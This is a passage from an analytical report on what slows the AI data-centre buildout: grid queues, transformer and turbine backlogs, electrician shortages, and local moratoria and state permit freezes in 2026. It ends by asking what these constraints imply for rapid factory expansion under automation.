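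Builders have mostly avoided the queue for grid connections rather than shortening it. Some generate their own power from gas. Others buy land that already has a connection, or pay the utility to expand, as Meta did in a deal with Entergy to fund a power plant. A cheaper option is to use less power at busy times. Patel and Dean cite a Duke University study that found the American grid could take another 76 GW if data centres cut their use for about 22 hours a year.

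Companies that generate their own power have to wait for equipment instead. Switchgear and transformers commonly take 12 to 18 months to arrive. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric are booked up for the next three to four years on their main product lines, and suppliers quote three to five years for one small transformer part. Manufacturers need two to three years to add capacity. In September 2025, Hitachi announced a transformer factory in Virginia that it doesn't expect to open until 2028.

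Turbine makers have reason to be careful about expanding, because they did so in the early 2000s in expectation of a surge in electricity demand, and the collapse that followed nearly bankrupted them. Patel and Dean think AI companies could afford to remove this risk by paying more for turbines. The three largest makers expect to earn about $100 billion from gas turbines over five years and invest around $5 billion a year in total. If customers paid twice as much, the extra $100 billion would cover twenty years of that investment. Since power generation is only about 7% of a data centre's cost, this would make the whole project about 7% more expensive.

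Buyers haven't gone nearly that far. They typically pay deposits of 10% to 15% to hold a place in the queue, order before finishing the design, and increasingly buy from Chinese manufacturers. By June 2026, waiting times had stabilised somewhat but were still over a year for most critical equipment.

On-site power can also bring new delays. Oracle planned to run Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in New Mexico, on its own gas turbines from late 2026. When the air permits were delayed, it switched to fuel cells in April 2026. These produce much less pollution, but they still need gas from a pipeline that hasn't been built. In March, the state land office had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029.

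Opinions differ on how common such delays are. The data company Sightline Climate said in February 2026 that as many as half of the world's data centres due that year could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that Sightline's data are weighted towards ambitious announcements by inexperienced developers. Their own forecast of what the largest companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months, and their forecast for other developers there by less than 5%. Both findings could be right, because a typical announced project may well be late while the companies that build most of the capacity have the money and experience to keep to their schedules.

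### Electricians

Building a data centre takes far more people than running one. The Abilene campus in Texas, which will serve OpenAI, had more than 9,000 workers at its peak, and its developer raised wages by 30% to attract them, according to Bontigui and colleagues. The campus will draw about 1.2 GW. At the same ratio of workers to power, the 38 GW due in the United States in 2027 would need about 285,000 workers if every project peaked at once.

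That is under 4% of the country's 8 million construction workers. But electricians do 30% to 40% of the work, so the boom could need around 100,000 electricians, or one in eight of the country's total. Bontigui and colleagues expect a national shortage of electricians to begin in 2027, with the worst gaps in Texas and Ohio. The operator QTS says pressure on labour has already raised its construction costs by 20% to 30% per megawatt.

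Higher wages bring electricians from other places and other kinds of work, but training new ones takes years. Builders have therefore moved work into factories. Installing the power and cooling equipment in a conventional AI hall takes about 12,000 hours of on-site labour per megawatt. Using factory-built equipment cuts that to 4,500 and reduces licensed electricians' hours by about 85%. Amazon says it can fit out a data hall this way in two to three weeks, down from up to fifteen. Some operators complain that factory-built units are unreliable and that repairs use up the time saved, so the gains may be smaller in practice.

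This shortage has cost builders money more than time so far. It is also the one that capable robots would most directly remove.

### Local opposition

Opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026. Residents complain about noise, pollution, water use and the cost of electricity. American local governments passed 173 moratoria, or temporary bans on new data centres, in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025, according to Davis and Olson. By August, most states had a city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In California, local governments passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans between June and October (Ortiz 2026, *California cities pull the plug on data centers*).

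By the day after the November midterm elections, voters had chosen tighter controls in 46 of 47 local ballot measures on data centres (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Edmond, Oklahoma, then extended its ban to June 2027. Memphis, where xAI built quickly in 2024, also has a temporary pause.

Many of the cancelled data-centre projects had no permits, power or equipment on order, so they might never have opened anyway. Developers cancelled or delayed $130 billion of projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that cancellations doubled in the third quarter and that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment came to a halt.

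Local moratoria have affected much less of the capacity that builders were about to finish. By October 2026, more than 300 moratoria covered areas with about 21 GW of planned data centres. SemiAnalysis expected them to delay only three projects, totalling about 2.3 GW, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of the other projects already had their permits or wouldn't need them until after the ban ended. Some moratoria applied where nobody had serious plans to build. When Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban in April, developers had less than 5 MW planned there.

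Builders usually respond to local opposition by going elsewhere. They often withdraw an application before a vote, so that opponents in other counties can't point to a public defeat, and then apply in a friendlier place. Some offer credits on local electricity bills. Moving abroad has mattered less, since about three quarters of the capacity forecast for 2027 is still in the United States.

Moving projects elsewhere is harder when whole states stop issuing permits. A New York order has delayed nearly 1 GW, and Oregon has frozen air and water permits until July 2027. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that Texas, the largest American market, froze state environmental permits for data centres on 21 September, including permits for on-site power. Texas was already auditing its queue for grid connections, and ERCOT, the grid operator, aims to file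 the results on 10 December. Many projects can absorb the delay if permits resume soon afterwards, but the freeze could last from eight months to nearly a year if the state waits for new legislation in 2027.

These freezes threaten capacity due in 2028 more than capacity due in 2027. About three quarters of the capacity due in the 20 leading states in 2027 is already under construction. SemiAnalysis forecasts another 62 GW nationwide in 2028, nearly 30% of it in Texas, and builders haven't started most of it. Local opposition is therefore the weakest of these constraints so far, but also the fastest-growing. The Texas freeze shows that places which welcome construction may stop doing so once there is a lot of it.

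### How far the lessons apply to factories

The boom is good evidence that an industry can expand very quickly without retiring its old buildings first. But much of the new capacity serves new demand, so cheaper rivals haven't taken customers from older data centres and forced their owners to choose between keeping and scrapping them. The boom is therefore weak evidence of how fast old factories would close.

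A data centre can also be built almost anywhere with power, land and a good connection, because it sends its product down a cable. A steelworks needs ore, and a warehouse has to be within reach of its customers, so builders of steelworks and warehouses would have fewer alternative sites if a town refused permission or a local grid was full. Data centres also need fewer staff than today's factories, though fully automated factories could need as few.

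Data-centre owners can also pay more than most. According to Bontigui and colleagues, a megawatt of AI computing brings in $12 million to $15 million a year, about 30% of what the building and chips cost. Few warehouse owners could justify paying electricians 30% more or paying twice as much for turbines. Under full automation, with growth near 60% a year, factories would have to earn even higher returns than today's data centres, and their owners would be at least as impatient.

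In a general expansion, industries would all be bidding against one another, whereas data centres could take scarce wafers from phone makers and scarce electricians from other building work. The four companies' spending in 2026 equals only about 0.8% of the value of American fixed assets, and some of it goes abroad. An economy growing at 59% a year would have to invest nearly eighty times as much relative to its capital. If a boom of today's size can fill transformer makers' order books for years, shortages at the start of a general expansion would be far worse.

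People still do nearly all the work of building data centres, so the boom doesn't show what would happen if machine labour were cheap. Robots that could do an electrician's job would end the shortage of electricians, and could also help transformer and turbine factories expand. Turbine makers might still hesitate to expand, because robots wouldn't guarantee that customers would keep buying.

Final testing has also been hard to speed up, even for the richest companies. The grid supply, generators and batteries only come together on site, so nobody can test the whole system in a factory. Some builders promise to finish in six to nine months, partly by testing less, which makes failures more likely once the data centre is running. Much of the work is checking that thousands of devices are wired and labelled correctly, which AI and robots could do around the clock. But they couldn't have done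 much for Project Jupiter, because its pipeline had no approved route.
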